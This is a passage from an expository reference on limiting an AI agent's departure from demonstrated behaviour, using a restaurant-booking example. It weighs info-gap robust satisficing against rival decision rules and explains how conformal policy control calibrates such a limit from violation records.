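| 8 | 0.40 only |
| More than 8 | None |

If the manager considers costs above 2 points unbelievable, the agent may choose from as little as the top 5 percent of bookings and still meet the requirement. If she takes costs of 5 points seriously, the same requirement and arithmetic limit it to no less than about the top 16 percent. The setting of 0.4 is a strict limit only if the highest average cost she finds believable is exactly 8 points. If that figure is lower, 0.4 is a cautious choice within a range of acceptable ones.

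The manager could still use 0.4 to protect herself against mistakes in her judgment of what is believable. That is sensible if she gains nothing from going further. But an agency that hopes for a windfall gives something up by stopping at 0.4, and it must consider how believable the larger errors are to decide whether the extra protection is worth it.

### Errors that the sets leave out

Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists used info-gap theory almost exclusively for errors in a model's parameters. The studies typically ignored errors in the model's structure and dependence between parameters, which can be just as severe. This criticism applies especially strongly to learning agents.

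The robustness of 8 has the same weakness. It covers any pattern of nonnegative hidden costs, but it depends on the agent keeping each action's likelihood ratio at or below 2.5. If imperfect training lets some ratios rise 25 percent higher, to 3.125, while the average proxy score stays at 80, the robustness falls to 6.4. If the agent sometimes takes an action that the demonstrator never takes, the robustness falls to zero.

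Dependence between bookings is also a problem, because some harms come only from a series of bookings. If each week's bookings were treated as one action, the sets would include series within a week, but the agent would have one seventh as many examples to learn from.

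## Whether robust satisficing is a sound rule of choice

Most of the objections so far concern how info-gap theory measures robustness. Someone could accept them all and still think that, without trustworthy probabilities, it is rational to choose whatever stays good enough in the widest range of cases. The travel agency's manager needs to know whether this claim is true, because it is the main reason to prefer the most robust setting of q.

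### Choosing a college

*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) defends robust satisficing with the example of a student who has offers from several colleges. The usual advice is to list what matters to her, weight each item, score every college on every item, and choose the college with the highest weighted total. But the scores are guesses, and so are the weights, since she is 17 and her interests may change. She also can't know how it will feel to study at a particular college, whether she will get along with her roommate, or whether the best biology professor will leave. She could attach a probability to each of these, but she would have little to base it on.

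Schwartz and colleagues suggest that she instead ask what would be good enough, and which college would be good enough under the widest range of circumstances. Suppose she cares most about field biology, and Brown has three relevant biologists while Swarthmore has one. If one biologist left, Brown would still suit her but Swarthmore wouldn't. Brown also has strong programs in music and molecular biology, in case her interests change. She can see all this without estimating the chance that anyone will leave.

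Herbert Simon also recommended settling for good enough, but for a different reason. Schwartz and colleagues read him as saying that people satisfice because they lack the mental capacity to find the best option, and that an ideal reasoner without that limit should still maximize. They think that even the ideal reasoner should satisfice when the necessary probabilities don't exist, because no amount of calculation will produce them. Satisficing is a practical shortcut if the student could get reliable probabilities with a lot of trouble, but it is the standard of rational choice if nobody could get them. They admit that the line between these cases is hard to draw.

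This difference matters for artificial agents, which may be able to calculate far more than people can. That could free them from the limits Simon described, but they still couldn't work out a cost that the records leave out.

The argument is easiest to accept when the leading options look about equally good. The differences between excellent colleges may be smaller than the errors in the student's scores, so she loses little by ignoring those differences. The colleges may still differ a lot in how well they would serve her if something went wrong. The argument is harder to accept when the robust option looks much worse on the best estimates. Even if she can't calculate expected values, that alone doesn't justify robust satisficing, because several other rules also work without a single set of probabilities.

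### Rival rules on one decision table

Suppose the manager must choose among an exact copy of the demonstrator, an agent that picks from the top 40 percent of the demonstrator's bookings, and one that picks from the top tenth. She fears that the restaurants in the top tenth share a supplier of contaminated shellfish. If they do, each of those bookings has a hidden loss of 440 points, which averages 44 points over all the demonstrator's bookings. Her evidence supports any probability of contamination from 0 to 60 percent.

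The table, calculated for this reference, gives each agent's average true result. *Regret* is how far an agent's result falls short of the best result any listed agent would have achieved in the same circumstances.

| Agent | Supplier safe | Supplier contaminated | Expected result at 60 percent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 50 | 6 | 24 | 45 |
| Top 40 percent | 80 | −30 | 14 | 36 |
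| Top tenth | 95 | −345 | −169 | 351 |

If the manager takes 3 percent as her best guess and maximizes the expected result, she will choose the top-tenth agent, which averages 82 points against 77 for the top-40-percent agent. But if the probability is 10 percent, her choice averages 51 points against 69 for the other agent, and at 60 percent it is disastrous. Mogensen and Thorstad see the core of the case for robustness in the worry that it seems unwise to optimize for one guess when the result could be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence allows.

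The next table shows what she would choose under several other rules. The shares in it weight every percentage point between 0 and 60 equally.

| Rule | What the manager looks for | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | The best worst result | Exact copy |
| Minimax regret | The smallest largest regret | Top 40 percent |
| Liberal | Any agent that is best under at least one probability | Any of the three |
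| Maximal | Any agent that no single rival beats under every probability | Any of the three |
| MaxMinEU | The highest minimum expected result | Exact copy |
| HurwiczEU, equal weights | The highest average of the minimum and maximum expected results | Top 40 percent |
| Domain criterion | The agent that is best over the largest share of the range | Top 40 percent, with 68% |
| Robust satisficing, requirement 60 | The agent that is good enough over the largest share | Top 40 percent, with 30% |
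| Robust satisficing, requirement 20 | The agent that is good enough over the largest share | Exact copy, with 100% |

The Liberal and Maximal rules set no limit on departure here, since they permit even the top-tenth agent based on probabilities below 5 percent. Mogensen and Thorstad object that such rules let a single probability outweigh all the others. MaxMinEU and HurwiczEU use only the most pessimistic and most optimistic expected results, so in problems with more possible outcomes they would give an option no credit for doing especially well under moderate probabilities.

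Robust satisficing takes the whole range into account, but the choice depends on the requirement. Even the most robust option can meet the requirement in only a small share of the range. For a requirement of 60, the top-40-percent agent is the most robust choice, yet it meets the requirement only if the probability of contamination is below about 18 percent.

### Succeeding in more cases

Saying that an option is good enough in *more* cases requires a way to measure the cases. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that such a measure is a probability distribution, which people are supposed to lack under deep uncertainty. Their paper concerns Robust Decision Making, a method developed at RAND in which analysts simulate many futures and look for policies that do well across them. One study they discuss compared greenhouse gas policies across 1,611 combinations of plausible values.

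The domain criterion, which RAND researchers cite as an inspiration, makes the measure explicit. Its inventor, Martin Starr, gave every possible assignment of probabilities equal weight. But as Leonard Savage pointed out, anyone who assigns probabilities to probabilities can average them into one figure. If the manager considers every value from 0 to 60 percent equally likely, the average is 30 percent. She could then choose the agent with the highest expected result, the top-40-percent agent, which averages 47 points. With a requirement of 20, robust satisficing would instead have her use the exact copy, which averages 37. She would give up 10 points on average to guard against uncertainty about a probability she can already set at 30 percent.

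Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. A measure over a set of options is a probability only if exactly one option is the true one, as exactly one face of a die comes up. The figures in the manager's range need not meet this condition. Some philosophers hold that an opinion should be as incomplete as the evidence for it. On this view, the right response to incomplete evidence is the whole range, and no single figure in it is correct. The share of the range where an agent succeeds is then a proportion but not a probability, like the share of a committee that supports a motion.

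This reply is plausible if the range reflects what the evidence leaves unsettled, but it doesn't work if suppliers are contaminated at a steady rate that the manager doesn't know, because then one figure is correct. Mogensen and Thorstad note that writers on deep uncertainty often describe probabilities as unknown, which suggests that these writers think a correct figure exists.

The reply is weaker still when analysts count possible states of the world instead of using probabilities, as most studies using RAND's method do. Exactly one state is the true one, so a measure over states behaves like a probability. If an agent meets its requirement in 700 of 1,000 simulated futures, that is little reason to trust it when the 300 failures include the most likely futures. The count also depends on how the analysts generated the futures, so it can fail the report's second test, that advice should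 survive a change of description.

The manager can sometimes choose an agent without a measure. In the shellfish example, every agent does worse as contamination becomes more probable. With a requirement of 60, the top-40-percent agent succeeds up to a probability of 18 percent, the top-tenth agent succeeds up to 8 percent, and the exact copy never does. The top-40-percent agent succeeds wherever either of the others does, so it ranks at least as high as they do however the probabilities are weighted. The objection becomes serious when each of two agents succeeds in some cases where the other fails, because their ranking then depends on the weights.

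### Ben-Haim's answer

Ben-Haim (2011), in *Uncertainty, Probability and Robust Preferences*, denies that a preference for the more robust option depends on hidden probabilities. His argument has three steps:

1. The preference doesn't require a uniform distribution, because infinitely many other distributions would also make the more robust option more likely to succeed.
2. It doesn't require belief in any of those distributions either. It would be enough to think that the true distribution is more likely than not to be one of them, or to think it more likely than not that this is so, and so on without end.
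3. Someone who holds none of these beliefs still has to choose, and common sense favors the more robust option. He quotes John Locke's comparison with a man who refuses to use his legs because he has no wings.

The first step is correct, but the second proves less than it seems to. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the robust option succeeds 51 percent of the time and its rival 50 percent, and a 40 percent chance that the robust option succeeds 10 percent of the time and its rival 90 percent. The true distribution then probably favors the robust option. But averaged over both cases, the robust option succeeds about 35 percent of the time and its rival 66 percent, so the rival is the better bet.

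Ben-Haim acknowledges that the third step is an appeal to intuition and that someone could reject it without contradiction. Locke's comparison shows that the manager has to choose something, but not that she should choose by robustness, since maximin or minimax regret would also give her a way to choose.

### Settling for good enough

Robustness doesn't require satisficing. The domain criterion is a robust rule, but it selects the option that is best in the most cases. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why anyone should instead choose the option that is good enough in the most cases. Simon's reason for satisficing was that it saves effort in a search, which doesn't apply when all the options are already known.

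The philosopher Michael Slote argued that people may rationally settle for less even when they could have something better without giving anything up. A homeowner, for instance, may accept a good price when a higher one would take no more effort. Many people find this hard to accept, and robust satisficing seems to allow something similar. Suppose the manager adds an agent that picks from the top 70 percent of bookings. If the requirement is 20, this agent and the exact copy both meet it over the whole range, so the rule ranks them equally, even though the top-70-percent agent has a higher expected result under every probability in the range.

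An option that does worse than another in every case is *dominated*. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition for rational choice, then using other grounds, such as dominance, to choose among the options that meet it. In the example, this would rule out the exact copy.

Their positive argument for satisficing comes from voting theory and treats each probability that the evidence allows as a voter. Under the domain criterion, each voter supports only its favorite option, as in a plurality election. Robust satisficing is like *approval voting*, in which each voter supports every option it finds acceptable.

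Under plurality voting, a popular option can lose when a similar option splits its support. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. The mixture wins if it is the only one on the ballot, but if there are two versions and its supporters split evenly between them, the tax wins with 40 percent against 30 and 30. Under approval voting, the tax would presumably still lose, because most supporters of one mixture would approve of the other too.

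The same thing can happen to a limit on departure, as a calculation for this reference shows. If the manager considers only the top-70-percent and top-40-percent agents, the top-40-percent agent is best over 53 percent of the range and wins under the domain criterion. Adding the top-tenth agent, which nobody would choose, takes 8 percent of the range from the top-40-percent agent, so the top-70-percent agent wins with 47 percent. With a fixed requirement of 60, the top-40-percent agent wins in both cases. This consistency is an important advantage here, because q can take any value and the list of settings compared is arbitrary.

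Minimax regret has the same problem, because adding a reckless option that the manager rejects can make her less cautious. Without the top-tenth agent on the list, the largest regret is 30 for the exact copy and 36 for the top-40-percent agent, so she should copy exactly. Adding the top-tenth agent raises the exact copy's largest regret to 45 and leaves the top-40-percent agent's at 36, so she should choose the top-40-percent agent instead.

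RAND's researchers often define a satisfactory result as one with low regret, partly because decision makers don't want to look foolish afterward. Zeelenberg (2015), in *Robust Satisficing via Regret Minimization*, proposes that people may robustly satisfice in everyday life by avoiding regret. Even if people do choose this way, it doesn't follow that they should. Mogensen and Thorstad think that avoiding such reversals matters more than avoiding regret. They add that a catastrophe nobody could have prevented is still a catastrophe, even though it involves no regret.

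They therefore favor what they call *fixed threshold robust satisficing*. The decision maker sets an absolute requirement for the expected result. The best option is the one that meets it under the largest measure of the probabilities that the evidence allows. They leave the question open because approval voting may be better than plurality voting and still be worse than other voting methods, some of which need no threshold.

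Robust satisficing also ignores how far an option falls short of the requirement. With a requirement of 60, the top-70-percent and top-tenth agents both succeed as long as the probability is no higher than about 8 percent, so the rule ranks them equally. But if the probability is 60 percent, their expected results are 27 and −169, respectively. Ranking them equally makes sense if any result below 60 would close the agency, because the size of the shortfall then makes no difference. If a larger shortfall means more poisoned clients, the manager needs a second requirement that rules out the worst results.

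### When robustness tracks the chance of success

In *The Paradox of Choice*, Ben-Haim (2015) stresses that the more robust choice is not necessarily the one more likely to succeed, and calls this "both a bug and a feature". Suppose a student wants a university with at least two great physicists, and must choose between one with four and one with five. The university with five is more robust because it can lose three and still have two, while the other can lose only two. But if the five work as a team that a rival could hire all at once, the university with four may be the safer choice.

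Robust satisficing would be much easier to defend if higher robustness always meant a higher probability of success. Ben-Haim (2011), in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, proves that it does under certain conditions. He calls these results *proxy theorems* because robustness can then stand in for the unknown probability.

One of his examples closely resembles the choice between copying and departing. An animal has one hour left to find food. Its current site yields exactly 1 unit of energy per hour, and another site yields an estimated 1.1 units per hour, with an error scale of 0.1. The table, calculated for this reference from his figures, compares moving after 6 minutes with moving after 24.

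| Energy needed | Time of move | Robustness | Lowest sufficient rate at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6 minutes | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 24 minutes | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| 1.05 | 6 minutes | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| 1.05 | 24 minutes | 0.17 | 1.08 |

For each requirement, the more robust choice needs a lower rate at the new site to succeed. Any rate high enough for the less robust choice is therefore high enough for the more robust one, so the more robust choice is at least as likely to succeed. An animal that needs 0.95 units does even better by staying where it is, and one that needs 1.05 does even better by moving immediately.

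The theorem behind this example has three main conditions. Success must depend on a single uncertain number. Raising that number must either always help or always hurt. The choice must not affect the uncertainty sets or the true probabilities.

The running example meets these conditions if all hidden costs fall on the top tenth of bookings and only their average is unknown. With a requirement of 60, the top-40-percent agent then succeeds whenever hidden costs average at most 8 points under the demonstrator, while the top-tenth agent succeeds only when they average at most 3.5. The top-40-percent agent is therefore at least as likely to succeed, however probable each average is.

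This may not hold if it is also uncertain which bookings carry the costs. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that hidden costs average 25 points and are spread evenly over all bookings, and a 30 percent chance that they average 5 points and all fall on the top tenth.

| Hidden costs | Chance | Result, top 40 percent | Result, top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points, spread evenly | 70% | 55 | 70 |
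| 5 points, all on the top tenth | 30% | 67.5 | 45 |

With a requirement of 60, the top-tenth agent has a 70 percent chance of success and the top-40-percent agent has a 30 percent chance. Yet the top-40-percent agent has a robustness of 8, more than twice that of the top-tenth agent. Each agent succeeds where the other fails, which also made the objection about hidden probabilities strong.

A more general theorem covers cases where the uncertainty changes with the choice, as it may when an agent moves away from its record. It requires the uncertainty sets and the true probabilities to be *coherent*, roughly meaning that the sets must reflect how the choice changes the odds. Suppose a cautious agent's true result is estimated at 65, with an error scale of 5, and a selective agent's at 80, with an error scale of 10. If the requirement is 60, their robustness is 1 and 2, respectively. If the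 results follow bell curves centered on the estimates, with the error scales as standard deviations, their chances of meeting the requirement are 84 and 98 percent.

The error scales don't have to be exactly right. The selective agent remains the better bet as long as its true standard deviation is below 20, twice the assumed figure. At 25, its chance of success falls to 79 percent, and it becomes the worse bet despite being the more robust agent. The manager usually knows least about the error scales of agents far from the demonstrations, so the theorem is least useful for judging large departures, which worry her most.

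Ben-Haim suggests that agents could find suitable uncertainty sets by trial and error, since agents that happen to use suitable sets survive more often. This is believable for foraging animals, because a species can survive the deaths of many individuals. But trial and error won't help an agency that would be shut down after its first serious failure.

These conditions are easy to overlook. In *Info-Gaps Methods for Decision Support*, a talk abstract, Ben-Haim (2007) describes theorems showing that under severe uncertainty a robust-satisficing decision is more likely to survive than one that optimizes the best model, but mentions no conditions. In *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival*, Ben-Haim (2014) presents the result as a theorem with necessary and sufficient conditions. Ben-Haim states in lecture slides that many systems don't meet them.

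### A standard of rationality or a practical method

Schwartz and colleagues present robust satisficing as a standard of rational choice. Thorstad (2025) argues more modestly that RAND's version is a *heuristic*, a practical procedure for reaching decisions, and that it doesn't define what makes a decision right.

Thorstad's example is the flood wall on the Thames, which planners wanted to last until 2100. If they built it too low, London could flood, and if they built it too high, taxpayers would pay more than necessary. Climate models couldn't reliably predict local water levels that far ahead. The planners could compare many wall heights across many combinations of water levels and urban development, look for new designs for the cases where the existing ones failed, and repeat the analysis. Thorstad thinks this method suits institutions because they can carry out long analyses, make decisions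 collectively, and have to explain those decisions to others.

If robust satisficing is only a heuristic, the manager can use it without settling whether it depends on hidden probabilities, but she needs evidence that it works. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that such evidence barely exists for long-term policy, because nobody has yet seen the long-run results. An agent that books dinners produces results every night, so the manager can find out fairly quickly whether robust settings meet ordinary requirements more often than the alternatives do. She can't use the same check for a harm that might occur once in a million bookings.

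## Calibrating the limit on data

The manager at the travel agency may not know how far her agent should depart from the demonstrator, but she may know how many serious complaints she can accept. *Conformal policy control*, which Prinster and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, begins with the user's *risk tolerance*, the highest expected rate of violations she will accept. A *violation* is a recorded breach of some rule, such as a booking that leads to a serious complaint. The method then uses records of the trusted behavior to calculate how far the agent may depart from it.

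### Choosing a setting from past cases

The method extends *conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). One of their examples is a program that marks the pixels in a medical image that may belong to a polyp. The more pixels it marks, the fewer it misses, but the less the marking tells a doctor. To choose a setting, they run the program on n images with known answers and calculate a cautious average for each setting:

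cautious average = (sum of the recorded losses + B) / (n + 1)

B is the largest possible loss on a single case. Including it in the average treats the next, unseen image as if it will have that loss. The method then uses the least cautious setting that keeps this average within the tolerance.

The expected loss on the next image is then at most the tolerance, whatever the distribution of losses. This requires the recorded images and the next one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely. The next image is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is their average, and the cautious average is at least that high. With 1,000 images and a tolerance of 10 percent, the program missed an average of 9.87 percent of polyp pixels over 1,000 random divisions of the data.

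The proof also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. An agent that departs from its demonstrator may not meet this condition, because its violation rate can fall and then rise. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can then fail by any amount up to B, because a bad setting can look safe by chance.

In an example calculated for this reference, an agency tests 50 settings on 99 cases. Every setting has a true violation rate of 15 percent, and the results at different settings are independent. With a tolerance of 10 percent, a setting passes if it has at most nine violations. Each setting has about a 6 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is about 95 percent. An agency that starts from the boldest setting and takes the first one that passes will probably choose an unsafe one. If it instead starts from a setting known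 to be safe, moves toward bolder ones and stops at the first failure, it chooses an unsafe one only if the first unsafe setting passes, which has about a 6 percent chance.

Prinster and colleagues search from the safe end for this reason. They give a counterexample with three possible losses in which the expected loss from this search is still one and a half times the tolerance, so their guarantee needs a further condition.

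### From a tolerance to a cap

Conformal policy control works as follows:

1. Record the actions and violations of a safe policy. Use part of the record to train an improved policy by any method, and keep the rest for calibration.
2. Declare a risk tolerance.
3. Choose a low cap. Give each action either its probability under the improved policy or the cap times its probability under the safe policy, whichever is smaller, and rescale the results to add up to one.
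4. Weight each calibration record by how many times more often the capped policy takes that action than the policy that produced the record.
5. Add an unseen case that has the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, and calculate the weighted average loss.
6. Raise the cap in steps, and stop before this cautious estimate would exceed the tolerance.
7. Draw actions from either policy, and reject some of them at random so that the rest follow the capped probabilities.

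As a toy case, suppose the agency has 99 calibration bookings, of which five led to serious complaints, all at the trattoria. The tolerance is 10 percent. The woman books the trattoria on 20 percent of nights. The improved agent would book it on 90 percent and split the other nights between the grill and the bistro in the same proportion as she does. The agent's likelihood ratio is therefore 4.5 for the trattoria and 0.125 for the other two restaurants. The table and the other figures for this case were calculated for this reference.

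| Cap | Nights at the trattoria | Weight of each complaint and of the unseen case | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 20% | 1 | 6/100 = 6% |
| 0.21 | 30% | 1.5 | 9/100.5 = about 9% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 3 | 18/102 = about 18% |

Together, the five complaints and the unseen case add six times the weight to the numerator of each fraction. The total weight of the 99 records stays at about 99 because bookings elsewhere count for less as those at the trattoria count for more. The first two settings are within the tolerance, but the third is not.

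With finer steps, the agency could raise the cap to about 0.25. Because of the rescaling, that cap lets the agent book the trattoria about 1.7 times as often as the woman does, or one night in three. Its average rating is then 64, compared with her 59. To run this agent, the agency can draw from a copy of the woman's behavior, keep every trattoria booking and reject about half of the others. It doesn't have to retrain anything, and it can later reuse the same two policies with a different tolerance. High-confidence policy improvement, by contrast, approves a finished policy or turns it down.

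If all five complaints had come from the bistro, the cautious estimate for the improved agent would be only about 5 percent even without a cap, so the agency could use the agent unchanged. The info-gap calculation had to assume that hidden costs fall wherever they would count most against the agent. Calibration uses the places where violations actually occurred, so it can give an agent credit for avoiding those places.

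### What the theorem guarantees

Prinster and colleagues proved that

expected loss ≤ tolerance + max(tolerance, B − tolerance) × instability

The *instability* is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration record replaces another. If each violation counts as 1, so that B is 1, and the tolerance is 10 percent, an instability of 3 percent raises the guaranteed limit to 12.7 percent. In the toy case, one fewer complaint would raise the cap by about a third, from about 0.25 to 0.34. The average change is much smaller because most replacements swap one ordinary booking for another and don't change the cap, but a limit based on five complaints is still not very steady.

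The theorem doesn't give a value for the instability. For the version of their method that adjusts the loss instead of the policy, Prinster and colleagues describe how to compensate for the extra term by running the procedure at a stricter tolerance, and they say a similar result would hold for policies. The agency therefore shouldn't treat the declared 10 percent as an exact ceiling.

Results for related methods suggest how much data a tight guarantee requires. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, studied the original selection rule without the condition that more caution never increases the loss. With 100 settings to choose from and losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the tolerance by at most 5.6 percentage points given 1,000 records, 1.8 points given 10,000, and 0.6 points given 100,000. They proved that this bound shrinks about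 as fast as possible for that rule. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, obtained a bound that shrinks faster when the loss changes smoothly with the setting and the average loss crosses the tolerance steeply. Neither analysis covers an agent that changes its own behavior, so the figures are only a rough guide.

The smoothness condition is easier to meet when the parameter being tuned controls the agent. Capping the likelihood ratio ensures that the agent's own probabilities vary smoothly with the cap, since a 1 percent change in the cap changes the probability of any action by at most about 1 percent. Nobody can ensure that a restaurant's complaint rate varies smoothly.

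The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of improvement, calculating them would mean considering every order in which the records could have arrived, so Prinster and colleagues treat all the earlier policies as a single mixture. They also estimate the largest weight from a sample of actions that might not include the action with the largest weight. The experiments therefore test an approximation to the procedure in the theorem.

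### How many records a rare harm needs

Suppose the agency's 99 records contain no violations. The cautious estimate for an exact copy is still 1/100, because the unseen case counts as a violation. These records therefore can't certify a tolerance of 0.1 percent, even for the safe policy. That would take 999 clean records. An agent that departs from the safe policy needs more records, roughly in proportion to its largest weight. The next table, calculated for this reference, shows this increase.

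| Tolerance | Clean records needed, exact copy | Largest weight 2.5 | Largest weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 23 | 900 |
| 1% | 99 | 248 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,498 | 99,900 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 2.5 million | 100 million |

The weights 2.5 and 100 correspond to quantilizers that choose from the top 40 percent and the top 1 percent, respectively. An agency with 1,000 clean bookings could certify a 1 percent tolerance for the first quantilizer but not for the second.

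A record with no failures can also be misleading. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an "empty-tail artifact", in which a study finds no failures at the rarest rates only because it ran too few trials. This happened in the paper's first analysis, where all 90 groups of trials at the three lowest failure rates contained no real failures. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 0.1 percent, 99 trials would show no failures 91 percent of the time, and 999 trials would show none 37 percent of the time.

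Passing with 999 clean records is therefore weak evidence about this particular policy. The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the records the agency might have collected, including those that would have led it to be more careful. A manager who wants to be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 clean records.

Researchers can sometimes test language models with fewer trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes making deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful answers more often, and reweighting the results to estimate how often the original would do so. This works because researchers can discard the harmful text. The agency can't test dinners this way, because booking dangerous ones could poison people.

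Even a certified low violation rate may not be low enough. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. At a rate of 0.1 percent, an agent that makes a million bookings would commit a thousand violations on average.

### Three experiments

The first experiment by Prinster and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions. GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. A filter kept only the claims whose confidence score exceeded a threshold, and the loss was the share of kept claims that were false. A higher threshold can increase this loss. For example, if an answer contains two true claims and a false one with a higher confidence score, removing only the true claims raises the loss from one third to one.

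The researchers used 70 percent of the questions for calibration and tried tolerances from 0.5 to 10 percent, averaging the results over 25 random splits. The share of false claims stayed at or below each tolerance. The filter kept at least as many true claims as two older methods, and often many more. The experiment tested only how to choose a setting, because the threshold changed what the filter removed and not how the model behaved. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether each claim agreed with a reference answer, so the measured share of false claims is only as reliable as those judgments.

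In the second experiment, an agent chose which data to learn from, using records on robot arms, aircraft wing sections and people's use of health care. Prinster and colleagues marked unusual records as likely to break a constraint. The agent preferred records it was uncertain about, and these tended to be the same ones. The agent started with 48 records, a fifth of them reserved for calibration, and added ten more one at a time. With a tolerance of 20 percent, the method kept violations at the desired level while the agent's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without this control.

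The 20 percent tolerance suited the small amount of data. With about ten calibration records, the cautious estimate of the violation rate is about 9 percent even for an exact copy of the demonstrated behavior with no violations, so the researchers could not have started with a tolerance of 5 percent.

The third experiment most resembles an agent that keeps departing further from its demonstrations. It used an artificial problem modeled on the design of biological molecules. Each design was a sequence of 32 symbols from an alphabet of 32, scored by how fully it contained four hidden patterns. Sequences that placed certain symbols next to each other were *infeasible*, like a protein that cells can't produce. The safe policy was a language model with 14 million parameters, trained on improvements found by a simple evolutionary search. The researchers then improved it over 20 rounds with a method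 that learns from pairs of better and worse sequences. They chose this method because it was known to produce many infeasible sequences.

Without control, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80 percent. Conformal policy control kept it near the declared tolerance while the scores continued to improve. With moderate control, the agent found slightly better sequences than with none, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

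This result shows that limiting departure can improve performance, although "moderate" here means a tolerance above 60 percent. That tolerance is reasonable when an infeasible sequence wastes one trial, but nobody would accept it for food poisoning. The experiment doesn't show that an agent held to a tolerance of 1 percent would also outperform an uncontrolled one.

### Under deep uncertainty

The method assumes very little about how rewards and violations arise, which makes it attractive when nobody trusts a model of them. But it needs a starting policy whose true violation rate is within the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues reply that any starting policy will do if its risk is acceptable to the user, who can set a loose tolerance when little is known. That is fair for common harms. If the agency's records show that 5 percent of the woman's bookings lead to complaints, it knows it can't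 set a tolerance of 1 percent. But for a harm that might occur once in a million bookings, the agency may have no way to check whether the woman's own rate is within the tolerance.

The method also counts only recorded violations, so an agent gets more freedom when records are poor. In the toy case, the capped agent can raise unrecorded harm to at most 1.7 times its old average, but the cap is that low only because clients complained. If nobody had collected complaints, the 99 records would contain no violations, and the cautious estimate for the uncapped agent would be about 4 percent. The agency would then approve the uncapped agent, even though unrecorded harm could become 4.5 times as common.

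Very large losses cause a similar difficulty. Instead of counting violations, the agency could limit the average loss to 8 points, the robustness calculated earlier for the top 40 percent. If the billion-point disaster is possible, B is a billion, and certifying even an exact copy would take about 125 million bookings without a loss. The agency could choose a smaller B to reduce that number, but the guarantee would no longer cover the disaster.

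Conditions must also stay stable, because reweighting corrects only for changes in the agent's own choices, not for a new illness or a change in who its clients are. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined prediction tasks in business data from before and after COVID-19 arrived. Standard tests detected a shift in every task but couldn't distinguish the tasks where conformal guarantees failed catastrophically from those where they held. The manager therefore can't rely on such tests alone to decide whether to stop her agent.

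Even in stable conditions, the guarantee holds only on average. If one client in ten is allergic to shellfish, an agent could harm every allergic client and still meet a 10 percent tolerance. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) found that average guarantees held for image-classification models while the worst-served classes went unprotected. *CLEAR* (2025) reports a simulation in which intervals meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time did so at most 70 percent of the time for unusual cases.

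The agency could calibrate separately for allergic clients, but each group would then need enough records of its own. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), guarantees for every individual case are impossible in the most general setting, so someone has to specify in advance which groups or shifts matter.

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) offers a different kind of protection by limiting the probability of treating someone who would be better off untreated. At the agency, this could mean limiting how often the agent replaces the woman's choice when that choice would have been better for the client. Nobody sees both dinners, so the method relies on observable substitutes for the missing outcome. Its strongest guarantee also requires a randomized experiment. The method addresses the complaint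 that a good average can hide individual losses, but its limit is still a rate across many people.

### Choosing a tolerance instead of a distance

A user who declares a tolerance does not have to search for a cap that produces the result she wants. Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with an optimizer that searches a two-dimensional space for high scores while trying to avoid regions that break a hidden constraint. They ran the ordinary optimizer at three settings of a parameter that controls how randomly it explores. It broke the constraint well over 40 percent of the time at all three, and a user could not have told from the parameter which setting, if any, would meet a 40 percent limit. With conformal policy control and a declared tolerance of 40 percent, the violation rate stayed below the limit at every setting, and the scores were similar or better.

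A tolerance also does better than a distance on the tests at the start of this reference. It can come from outside, since a regulator could set a limit on complaints but is unlikely to have a view on likelihood ratios. The tolerance doesn't change if the dinners are rescored out of 10, but it does change if a serious complaint is redefined, so the manager should settle that definition before she sees which agent it would permit. Evidence can also show that the resulting limit is wrong, because some assumption has failed if the agent's complaint rate stays well above 10 percent over many bookings.

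Someone still has to choose the tolerance, and even a well-founded one doesn't ensure that the agent will be good enough. In the toy case, an average rating of 60 requires booking the trattoria on at least 23 percent of nights, and the tolerance allows up to about 34 percent, so the manager can reach that rating within the tolerance. An average of 70 would require 48 percent. She would then have to accept more complaints or lower ratings, or find a restaurant that clients like as much and complain about less.

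## Revising the limit while the agent is working

After each batch of bookings, the agency's manager can widen the agent's limit, keep it, return to an earlier setting, or have the agent ask the woman what she would do. New records also let the manager recalibrate the cap. But the records cover only what somebody has tried, and some trials do damage that no later setting can repair.

### Why an agent cannot simply try everything

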